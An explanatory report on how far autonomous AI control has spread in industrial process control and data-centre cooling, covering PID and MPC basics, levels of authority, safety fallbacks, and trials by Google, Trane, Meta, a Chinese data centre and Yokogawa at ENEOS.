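# Autonomous AI control in industrial plants and power grids: how far it has been deployed and how fast it is spreading

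## How plants and grids are controlled, and what counts as AI control

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels in industrial equipment close to chosen values. Refineries, chemical works, water-treatment plants and large cooling systems depend on it, and power grids use related methods to keep generation in step with demand. Most of it has run automatically for decades using rules written by engineers, without any machine learning. Some plants now use machine learning as well. In most of them, a model analyzes plant data and gives staff advice. In a few, the model's output moves equipment directly, without anyone approving each change.

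*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) dates process control as a discipline to about 1920, when continuous plants became too large to post one operator at each valve. The first automatic controllers switched fully on or off, which made the process oscillate. Proportional controllers, which adjust a valve in proportion to the error, stopped the oscillation but left a small permanent error that operators corrected by hand. Instrument makers then automated this correction, and in 1939 the Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose controller with all three terms still in use (proportional, integral and derivative).

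### From the sensor to the control room

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of field devices, which include sensors that take measurements and actuators, usually valves or variable-speed pumps, that respond to them. A controller connects the two by comparing a measurement with a target value, the *set point*, and adjusting a *manipulated variable*, a quantity it can change directly, such as a valve opening. This is called closed-loop control when software does it repeatedly without a person entering each action.

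The standard controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between set point and measurement, its output is

u = u₀ + K [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d (de/dt) ]

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term responds to error that has built up over time, as operators once did when they trimmed by hand. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes K, Tᵢ and T_d for each loop. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives an estimate of 5 billion PID loops worldwide. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), this simple formula works so widely because most chemical processes run near a steady state, where a linear approximation of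 their behaviour is good enough. PID control works less well on strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state where the plant needs to run.

In a large plant, a distributed control system (DCS) runs these loops and gives operators their screens and alarms. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to monitor and switch equipment that is far apart, as on a pipeline or a grid.

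A PID loop controls one variable. Advanced process control (APC), the layer above, coordinates several variables across a whole unit. In industry, the term usually means model predictive control. Skogestad also counts simpler schemes that link PID loops with ratios, selectors and other fixed logic, and in his experience these remain the main tool outside refining and petrochemicals. Another layer can calculate the most profitable set points, but he reports that industry usually has no such layer, so people do that work or engineers build it into the control logic below. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* place an operator, a process engineer and a manager above the PID loops, and note that manual control is still common.

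Controlling the liquid level in a distillation column is an example of how the layers divide the work. The column separates a mixture by boiling it, and the heavier liquid collects at the bottom and leaves through an outlet valve. The column can flood if the level is too high, and the pump below it can run short of liquid if the level is too low. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Who or what acts | What changes | How often |
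|---|---|---|
| Flow controller (PID) | Opening of the outlet valve | Continually, correcting within seconds |
| Level controller (PID) | Set point of the flow controller | Continually, correcting within about a minute |
| APC | Set points for level, steam and feed | Every minute or few minutes |
| Operator | Targets and limits for the APC, or the valve itself in manual mode | A few times a shift, more in a disturbance |
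| Interlock | Feed or steam, which it shuts off | Only when the level crosses a trip limit |

Each layer has to be slower than the one beneath it. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a factor of at least 4 and preferably 10. The minimum of 4 comes from the response of a simple loop with time constant τ, which covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new set point in time t. At t = 4τ that fraction is 98.2%, so the lower loop has practically reached its set point before the upper one moves again. For example, a level loop above a flow loop with a time constant of 5 seconds should have a time constant of 20 to 50 seconds. The loops begin to interfere with each other at a factor of about 3 or less. The rule also applies to an AI system placed above existing loops.

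Interlocks are separate from this hierarchy. An interlock is a fixed protective rule that overrides any controller, such as one that closes the feed valve if the level passes a trip limit. Engineers commonly give it its own sensor and logic, because the failure of a shared sensor would disable both control and protection. Functional safety is the discipline of showing that such protective functions fail at an acceptably low rate. It grades that rate by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4.

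### The same arrangement on a grid

On a power grid, the controlled quantity is frequency rather than liquid level. When generation falls short of demand, frequency drops below its nominal value, which is 60 hertz in North America. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes what happens after a large generator is lost. Governors on the remaining generators sense the drop locally and raise output within milliseconds to seconds, with no outside command. If frequency falls to a preset value, under-frequency relays disconnect predefined loads within seconds or less. These relays, and the ones that isolate faulty lines, are the grid's nearest equivalent to interlocks.

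Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to nominal. Automatic generation control does that over roughly one to ten minutes. SCADA collects frequency, generator output and cross-border flows, typically every two to six seconds. Software computes how far the area is out of balance and sends generators either raise-and-lower pulses or megawatt set points. Dispatchers in the control room make further adjustments by hand and arrange reserves for the hours ahead. In many countries the control room belongs to a transmission system operator, the organisation that keeps the high-voltage grid balanced and within its limits.

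Automatic generation control changes the output of power stations without a person approving each change. It does not learn from data, however, so the absence of human approval cannot define AI control.

### How MPC and reinforcement learning choose an action

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to look ahead. At each step it searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a cost, in a typical form

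J = Σₖ [ (yₖ − yₛ)ᵀ Q (yₖ − yₛ) + Δuₖᵀ R Δuₖ ]

where yₖ is the predicted state of the controlled variables k steps ahead, yₛ their set points and Δuₖ the change in the controller's outputs. Q sets how much a miss matters and R how much to discourage abrupt moves. The search excludes sequences that break a limit, such as a maximum pressure. The controller applies only the first move, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes this cycle for a small energy plant, along with a rule-based controller that can run the plant alone if the optimisation fails. The weak point is the model. Engineers commonly fit a linear one to tests on the plant, and *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes that wear and damage then change how the plant behaves, so someone has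 to keep checking and refitting. Ordinary MPC counts as automatic control without learning, since the model stays as the engineers left it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer specifies what the controller observes, which actions it may take and a numerical reward to maximise, and an algorithm works out from data or simulation which actions earn the most reward over time. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied a method close to the one used to cool Google's data centres to the chilled-water plants of two other facilities. Every five minutes their controller read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, and the reward was the negative of the energy used. Neural networks trained on past operation predicted the energy use and the effect on each constrained measurement for up to 100,000 candidate actions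 at a time. The controller discarded candidates likely to break a constraint and usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally explored another to gather information.

Luo and colleagues count it as an advantage over MPC that their RL controller didn't need anyone to write down the physics of the building. But RL needs data showing how the plant responds to different actions, and such data is scarce. They had less than a year of records from the old controller, whose fixed rules had often repeated the same actions. Models trained on those records often ignored the action when predicting energy use, which made them useless for choosing one. Better data came only from running the new controller on the real plant, at about 300 samples a day. A simulator can supply data much faster, but somebody has to build it, so RL removes the need for a hand-built model only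 where operators will accept learning from the plant itself. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, and its customer built a simulator before Yokogawa's RL controller took over two valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant.

### Four levels of authority

How a system reaches its answer is separate from what it is allowed to do, which can be divided into four levels of authority. On the column, a system that may *observe* flags a level sensor whose readings have begun to drift. A system that may *recommend* shows the operator a better valve opening, and the operator decides whether to enter it. A system that may *act after approval* prepares the change and sends it to the DCS once the operator accepts. A system that may *act within set limits* moves the valve every minute without approval, anywhere between, say, 35% and 50% open. Recommending is the plain form of advisory mode. When approval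 is required, a person still makes the decision, although software carries it out. Only the last level is closed-loop control by AI.

Other scales sort systems differently, so a level number on one does not match the same number on another. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also has four levels based on human control, but its top level is an application that completes tasks without human intervention under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. That is much broader than permission to act within set limits. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks industrial agents by capability, from tools that assist with a task to agents that improve themselves. Capability does not determine authority. A plant may limit a very capable agent to giving advice while letting a PID loop, which responds only to one error signal, adjust valves continuously.

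An AI system that needs human approval can, in practice, act almost independently. An operator who accepts every suggestion within two seconds still has formal authority but checks very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework for software agents in general, describes an "approver" as a user whom the agent consults only for failures, high-risk states or actions that need consent. It lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem.

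For government security agencies, the important distinction is between passive and active systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The voluntary guidance advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and tells owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. The established and potential uses it lists are mostly detecting anomalies, predicting maintenance needs and supporting decisions, but they also include small pre-trained models on local controllers for tasks such as load balancing.

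### Set points or valves, frozen or retrained

An AI system with permission to act can work at different layers of the control hierarchy. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned models that supply set points in place of the optimisation layer, and others that replace the MPC beneath it. If the AI sends a set point to a PID controller, the PID loop still handles fast disturbances, and a lost connection can leave the plant holding the last set point. If the AI sets the valve opening directly, it replaces the PID controller too and must react as fast as the process requires. If the program then stalls, the valve stays in place while the liquid level changes.

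Engineers also call a PID set point the "manipulated variable" of the layer above it, but here the term means the physical quantity at the bottom, such as the valve opening or pump speed. Sending set points is not always gentler than controlling these quantities directly, because a badly chosen set point can push a plant towards its limits even when every PID loop works perfectly. The 12 settings in the trials by Luo and colleagues included commands to switch equipment on and off.

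A model may also stop learning before it goes into service or keep learning afterwards. A frozen model continues to behave as it did in testing, but the plant changes. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up and regain it at once after cleaning, and temperature sensors that drift until someone recalibrates them. They retrained their model every day on all the data so far. Daily retraining keeps the model current, but nobody has tested each day's controller in exactly that form. Operators can also keep the model frozen and install a new version on a planned date, which leaves time to test the replacement.

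### What the system can change, and what takes over

Readers can tell little from a system's label about how much control the AI has. Yokogawa (2023) defines "autonomous control AI" as AI that works out the best control method independently and copes, to a certain extent, with situations it has not met before. The definition does not cover how far the AI may move a valve. Luo and colleagues call their controller's outputs "recommendations", although the cooling plant carried them out automatically. TechTarget, a trade publication, suggests that buyers of industrial agents ask whether the agent is recommending or acting, and what it can do without approval. For equipment control, four questions matter most: what the system can change, within what limits, who can stop it, and what takes over when it stops.

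Software can guarantee limits on its own commands but not on how the plant responds. Luo and colleagues' controller could never break its 59 constraints on actions. For another 24 constraints, on measurements such as temperatures, it could only avoid actions that it predicted would cause a violation. The power to stop a system is also of little use if the first sign of trouble comes too late to act on. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation without waiting for the AI system to fail outright.

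The fallback control is whatever takes over from the AI. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system could switch back to its own programmed rules. It also checked the AI's commands for safety, and could alter them, before passing them to the equipment. Where operators used to set a valve by hand, the fallback may be a person, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need to take over.

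## Data-centre cooling at Google and other operators

Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved the cooling of some of its data centres from AI recommendations to direct AI control. Meta and a research group in China have since used learned controllers to run cooling equipment, and a Google team has tried one in ordinary buildings.

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical data centre, pumps send cold water to air-handling units, where fans blow air across cold coils and into the aisles between the server racks. The warmed water returns to chillers, which work like large refrigerators. A second water loop, the condenser loop, carries heat from the chillers to cooling towers outdoors. One machine can often work harder so that another can work less, and the cheapest combination changes with the weather and the server load.

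### From recommendations to direct control

Google (2016) announced that it and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had built a system that ran in advisory mode, recommending settings for this equipment. They trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings likely to break an operating limit.

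Google tested the system at a live data centre, switching the recommendations on and off, and reported that cooling used 40% less energy with them on. According to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*, Google had first tried the technology on 1% of its servers, had since expanded it to a double-digit percentage, and planned to use it in all its data centres the following year.

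*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned better practices from the AI system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By Google's account, then, the request for direct control came from the operators whose approval the system had needed.

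The new system had authority to act within set limits. Every five minutes, cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. From the combinations that met its safety constraints, the software picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. The system could make up to 288 rounds of changes a day, far more than operators could reasonably check.

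Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before a command reaches the equipment, the software estimates its own uncertainty and discards low-confidence actions. Commands then pass a two-layer check, first against limits the operators wrote and then against the local system's own limits. While the AI is in charge, the cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for broken constraints. If the AI breaks one, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden jumps in the settings. The old rules remain available as a fallback. Operators can override the AI or exit AI control at any time.

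The local check matters most if the cloud model goes wrong, because it applies limits stored on site and doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Gamble and Gao describe the design but don't say how often any of the mechanisms had to intervene, so their account gives little evidence of how well the protection has worked.

Google also kept the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for reliability. At launch, the plants used 12% less power per ton of cooling than before AI control (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). Nine months later, they used around 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. But the controller launched around September and the savings are plotted as a trailing average, so the mix of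 seasons in the average also changed. One operator singled out the controller's use of winter conditions to make colder water. Gamble and Gao don't explain how they corrected for weather, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from learning.

### The dispute over the 40%

The 40% saving Google reported in 2016 is still cited more widely than the later 30% figure. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators would save.

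Later coverage has also exaggerated the claim. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a 40% cut across Google's global fleet and a 15% improvement in overall PUE, but Google had reported a test at one live data centre and a 15% cut in PUE *overhead*, the part of the ratio above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15% would lower the PUE to about 1.10. Cutting the whole ratio by 15% would lower it to 0.95, which is impossible because a site can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

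The best-documented criticism of DeepMind's 40% figure, that it lacked peer review and reproducibility, is misattributed. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, credit it to a 2018 paper by a Google team, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, which contains no such criticism. In that paper, Lazic, Lu and colleagues accept that DeepMind had shown machine learning could improve PUE, and call their own work complementary because it controlled fans and water valves on the server floor, not the chilled-water plant. The closest thing to a complaint is in the reviews that the conference, NIPS (2018), published alongside the paper, where one reviewer noted that the experiments included no comparison with DeepMind's system.

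The objection is still fair, because Google's announcement shows a typical day of testing but doesn't state how long the test ran or how Google allowed for weather and server load. Google promised a publication explaining the method. A detailed account of a closely related algorithm appeared in 2022, but its results came from other buildings.

Lazic and colleagues were more open about how much a result depends on the way it is measured. Their controller made small random changes to the fans and valves for about three hours, within a safe range, and fitted a linear model to the response. It then used that model for predictive control, recalculating every 30 seconds. The controller's own cost function averaged 116.7 over one day of this, compared with 142.2 over a week of the existing PID control. Jadhav and Liu quote this 17.9% fall as the paper's cost reduction. The saving in dollars was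 6% with the same temperature targets as the PID loops, and about 9% when the controller regulated the air in front of the servers directly. PID control was cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

It is unclear how much of Google's cooling runs under AI control today. In Trellis' 2018 article *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Jim Gao of DeepMind said that the system was live in "multiple Google data centers" and that Google planned to add more. Google had evidently not reached the full coverage once planned for 2017, at least for direct control. Its current web page on the subject, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives a fleet-wide PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. The low PUE doesn't establish how much cooling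 AI controls, because good building design also lowers PUE.

A large percentage cut in overhead may save little electricity at an efficient site. A 15% cut would save about 1.2% of total electricity at a PUE of 1.09, compared with about 5.3% at 1.54, the average that Google quotes from an Uptime Institute survey.

### BCOOLER: how the published controller chooses

The fullest public description of this family of controllers comes from trials that Luo and colleagues ran with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Their algorithm, BCOOLER, adapts the one from Google's data centres to plants with several chillers and less steady demand. They tested it at two plants, one cooling part of a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

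Every five minutes, ten neural networks use 50 sensor readings to score candidate combinations of BCOOLER's 12 settings. The networks share one design, but each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions differ most where the training data are least informative. For each combination, each network predicts energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement will reach. The average of the ten predictions is μ and their standard deviation is σ.

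For a measurement with an upper limit u, the controller keeps an action a only if

μ_c(a) + α σ_c(a) ≤ u

where c stands for the constrained measurement. From the actions that survive every such test, it usually takes the one with the smallest value of

μ_E(a) + α σ_E(a)

where E stands for energy use. The number α sets how heavily uncertainty counts against an action, and Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

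Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) and three candidate actions remain. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Action | Predicted temperature, μ_c ± σ_c (°F) | μ_c + σ_c | Allowed? | Predicted power, μ_E ± σ_E (kW) | μ_E + σ_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.7 | 45.3 | No | 400 ± 10 | 410 |
| B | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 44.4 | Yes | 415 ± 30 | 445 |
| C | 43.8 ± 0.3 | 44.1 | Yes | 425 ± 8 | 433 |

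Action A has the lowest predicted power, and its average predicted temperature is within the limit. The controller rejects it because the networks' temperature predictions vary enough to put 45.3°F within one standard deviation of the average. It then chooses C over B because C has the lower total, even though B has the lower average power.

BCOOLER explores in 5% of its decisions, because a controller that always avoided uncertain actions would never collect data on how well they work. When exploring, it reverses the sign on the energy uncertainty, which gives B a score of 385 and C a score of 417, and then picks at random, favouring the lower score. B becomes the more likely choice, and A stays excluded because the temperature test still applies. The team retrained the networks daily, so if BCOOLER tries B, the plant's response becomes training data that night or the next day.

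Because σ measures only how much the ten networks disagree, the rule will treat a wrong answer as safe if they all agree on it, which can happen when they are trained on the same misleading data. The early models that ignored the actions showed a similar problem, and Luo and colleagues responded with a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, at a low cooling load a model should predict that running two chillers takes more energy than running one. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

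Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers and let the learned model choose the rest. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but starting or stopping a chiller has consequences for hours, and one constraint allowed each change only once every two hours.

### Two three-month trials

Controllers are hard to compare in a working building because conditions change from day to day. In the live tests, Luo and colleagues alternated control daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based system. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Each test lasted three months.

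BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it broke limits on measurements about as often. The old rules had been tuned in preparation for the trials, so the baseline was probably better than an average plant's. This makes these savings more persuasive than larger figures from a simple before-and-after comparison.

The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load, when the plant had spare capacity and more than one sensible way to run. On hot, busy days the machines were near their maximum, so the choice of how to run them mattered less. The measured saving also rose during the trial, as it had in Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues suggest that better models from more data, software fixes made along the way, and autumn weather that left more room to optimise may have contributed, but they couldn't separate these effects.

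Some of the gain came from a trade-off that the old rules handled crudely. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder to make the condenser water colder, which saved more power in the chillers than it added in the towers. It also learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. In one case a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, on which the limit was 45°F, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F and got water at 45°F. This was efficient, but sensor drift is still awkward for a learned controller, because once a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would deliver water 2°F above the limit until the model adjusted.

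BCOOLER learned slowly because it collected only about 300 samples a day, yet building managers expected it to match the old rules within a few weeks. Trane's historical records held about ten times as much data as BCOOLER had generated, but the team eventually trained on BCOOLER's data alone, because the old rules had always changed certain settings together, which made it impossible to tell what each one did. Lazic and colleagues had found the same thing in Google's data centre, where a model built from three hours of data with deliberately varied settings controlled cooling more cheaply than one built from a week of data recorded under PID control.

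The constraints took even more human effort. Building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write down every rule in mathematical form. The team worked with them and with Trane to define the 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The upper bound on one temperature was a nested formula involving six other quantities. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permissible action, so it returned control of the plant to the old rule-based controller. When the team noticed the old controller taking a sensible action that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, they relaxed those constraints.

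A Trane operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept BCOOLER's commands. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, and either company could end AI control by hand. After either, a person had to flip the switch again to restart AI control.

### Learning from records alone

Operators of commercial data centres are unlikely to welcome experiments on their cooling. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained their controller entirely on existing records, a method called offline reinforcement learning, and then ran it in two server rooms of a large data centre in China. They had 15 to 20 months of data per room, or 140,000 to 180,000 samples.

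Their controller had deeper access to the equipment than BCOOLER. Instead of sending temperature targets to existing loops, it set the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit every five minutes, in place of the PID controllers. In a room with 11 units, that means 22 manipulated variables. The reward it tried to maximise was

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − λ))

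Here f is a unit's fan speed, o is its valve opening, T is a temperature in the cold aisle, with limit ρ, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, with limit λ. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β values balance the terms. Fan speed is cubed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% slower needs about 27% less power. The logarithmic terms act as soft limits. The penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and about 3 at three degrees above it. BCOOLER rejects actions that its model predicts will break a limit, whereas this reward only penalises them.

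Old records from PID control leave out much of the possible operating range, a problem Luo and colleagues also met. Zhan and colleagues dealt with it by building some physics into the model. They linked each sensor to its neighbours and to nearby cooling units, and required the model's predictions forward and backward in time to agree. During training, they also penalised the controller for straying far from recorded actions. In use, the controller averaged each command with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes.

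The data-centre operator first let the controller run four units per room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The experiments ran between January and December 2024 and totalled more than 2,000 hours. Zhan and colleagues report no breaches of safety or operating limits, and savings of 14% to 21% compared with PID control.

Those percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers. The measure was the energy used by these units divided by the energy used by the servers. In one room, it fell from about 6.0% to 4.9% with every unit under AI control. The units' power use fell from about 37 kilowatts to 30, beside a server load of around 620, a saving of roughly 1% of what the servers used. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have increased the load on the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of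 the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water after the switch, but they don't report chiller energy.

The PID baseline for the headline figures came from a few hours on two days in May. The runs with every unit under AI control took place in autumn and lasted about one day in one room and just over two days in the other. In a longer test in one room, the AI controlled four units for 14 days before they returned to PID control for the next 14. The AI was more efficient at every server load, and both methods kept the cold aisles below 25°C.

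Zhan and colleagues also built a small test room with 22 servers, where they could try rival methods that a production site would not have accepted. Two other RL methods used little energy there by letting the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit, so energy savings are hard to judge without temperature records.

### Meta's simulator-trained controller

In an engineering post of September 2024, Meta describes a controller, trained in a physics-based simulator, that had directly set the supply airflow at one pilot data-centre region since 2021. Zhan and colleagues argue that controllers trained in simulators are hard to deploy because simulators differ too much from real server rooms. Meta's experience is evidence against this, at least for a simpler task.

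Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, adding mist when the air is too hot or too dry. The volume of air determines how hard the supply fans work and how much water the misting uses. The old control system calculated its airflow set point from a few inputs with simple, roughly linear logic. To replace that calculation, Meta trained a controller using a simulator of the building that includes its geometry, materials, equipment and control strategies. Training starts from a real past situation, tries many airflow settings in the simulator and keeps those with the best reward. The controller learns from these to choose an airflow for any situation, including weather the site has never had.

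During Meta's pilot, fan energy fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within the permitted range. The AI sets one target, and the existing system still runs the fans. This is a far smaller task than coordinating 22 fan speeds and valve openings, and probably easier to simulate. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres and expected significant energy and water savings over a couple of years.

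### What the percentages measure

The savings in these trials have different denominators, so a bigger number does not mean a better controller.

| Trial | What the AI set | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Nothing; operators carried out its advice | Recommendations switched off, one site | 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Cooling-plant actions | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30%, in power per ton of cooling |
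| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | A week of PID control | About 9% of server-floor cooling cost |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller-plant set points and some on/off commands | Tuned rules, on alternating days | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in two server rooms | PID control | 14% to 21% of air-cooling-unit energy, relative to server energy |
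| Meta | One airflow set point | The original control system | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water |

The alternating-day trials deserve the most weight because they had the fairest comparison and measured savings across the whole chiller plant. Those savings are near the bottom of the table.

A weak baseline can make almost any control method look good. Jadhav and Liu modelled the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Its pumps ran at fixed seasonal speeds and moved 2.9 times the minimum safe flow of water. In their simulation, ordinary mathematical optimisation with no machine learning in the controller cut energy use by 27.8%, even with limits on how fast the equipment could change. Better conventional control may also achieve some of the savings credited to AI elsewhere.

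Most of the research literature offers weaker evidence than these trials. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 control studies by their abstracts and found that 18 had tested their method only in simulation, while 5 had tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. They could not rank the different families of methods because the reported savings overlapped too much.

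### Why cooling came early

Direct AI control is easier to accept in cooling because temperatures in a large water system change over minutes. A controller can therefore work in five-minute steps, with time for checks between them. BCOOLER had to produce an answer within one minute, which was long enough to score 100,000 options. The slow pace also limits the harm a poor decision can do before the next reading. This advantage is smaller in machines like Frontier, where Jadhav and Liu describe rapid swings in heat as the computing work changes.

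Data centres already have many sensors, because operators had to watch for overheating. The goal, cutting energy use, is also easy to measure, and few other industrial goals are so simple to express in one number. An energy meter gives the controller a score every few minutes, and the owner can use the same meter to check whether the project is paying off.

Owning the buildings, the servers and the AI also helped Google, because the company took the risk, received the savings and could decide for itself how far to trust the system. In the Trane trials, the AI team had to negotiate constraints with a supplier and the building managers, and Zhan and colleagues had to earn access to the cooling units a few at a time.

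Each site already had a conventional control system to fall back on, which had run the cooling alone for years, so switching off the AI raised energy use somewhat but didn't stop the cooling. The worst likely result of a mistake was overheated or damaged servers, which is expensive but far less dangerous than a chemical release.

The technology is still not easy to copy from one building to the next. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked at their sites without significant changes. A checklist of data faults from the first building, such as stuck sensors and mismatched units, made checking the data at the second much quicker. But they wrote that the method could have a large-scale impact only if it could be extended to new facilities without significant engineering work at each one.

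## Reinforcement learning in a Japanese chemical plant and a Saudi gas plant

Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, runs the plant, and Yokogawa supplied the controller. Yokogawa has since put several such controllers into operation at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Unlike the cooling controllers, those at both sites have to keep a product within specification while saving energy.

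### A column that operators still ran by hand

The Yokkaichi column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons with close boiling points. The column is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money to make. Operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady, because fluctuations can harm the quality of the butadiene. Changes in the air temperature and the feed kept upsetting this balance.

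Much of the plant already ran automatically, but operators were adjusting two valves on this column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The Yokogawa-sponsored article reports on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC). Operators had to anticipate how moving a valve would affect the level, and they often had to make extra corrections after disturbances.

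Sakura said ENEOS wanted a process with frequent operator actions, a clear objective and useful data, and didn't want to replace PID or APC where they worked well. This was sensible engineering, but it also made a large saving more likely, because the AI had to outperform people making an adjustment every 15 minutes rather than a well-tuned automatic controller.

Yokogawa's system sets the valve openings directly, with no PID loop beneath it.

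### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. It combines a cautious learning rule, dynamic policy programming, with a kernel method for handling many sensors and a factorial method for handling many valves.

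The learning rule comes from *Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010). A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state x, where a plant's state is its current set of sensor readings. From the usual reward, Azar and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from a baseline policy π̄, which they then replace with the improved policy, round after round. At each step the controller earns

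r − (1/η) Σₐ π(a|x) log[ π(a|x) / π̄(a|x) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small η makes the penalty heavy, so the changes are gradual.

From this objective they derive a rule that keeps a preference Ψ for every action in every state and updates it in rounds:

Ψₖ₊₁(x,a) = Ψₖ(x,a) + r(x,a) + γ E[Mₖ(x′)] − Mₖ(x)

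Here x′ is the next state, E the average over the states that may follow, and γ a discount just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Mₖ is the average preference in a state, weighted by the policy's current probabilities. An action gains preference when its reward and prospects beat what the present policy expects on average from the same state. The preferences then determine the new probabilities:

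πₖ(a|x) = exp(ηΨₖ(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηΨₖ(x,b))

Suppose a controller can close a valve slightly, leave it alone or open it slightly, with invented values of −0.5, 0 and 1 respectively for reward plus prospects. These values would normally change from round to round, but the table holds them fixed and uses η = 1.

| Action | Probability at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
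| Close slightly | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| Leave alone | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| Open slightly | 33% | 63% | 84% |

A method that always switched to whichever action looked best would have opened the valve every time after the first round, based on a single estimate. Plant data are scarce, so early estimates are often wrong.

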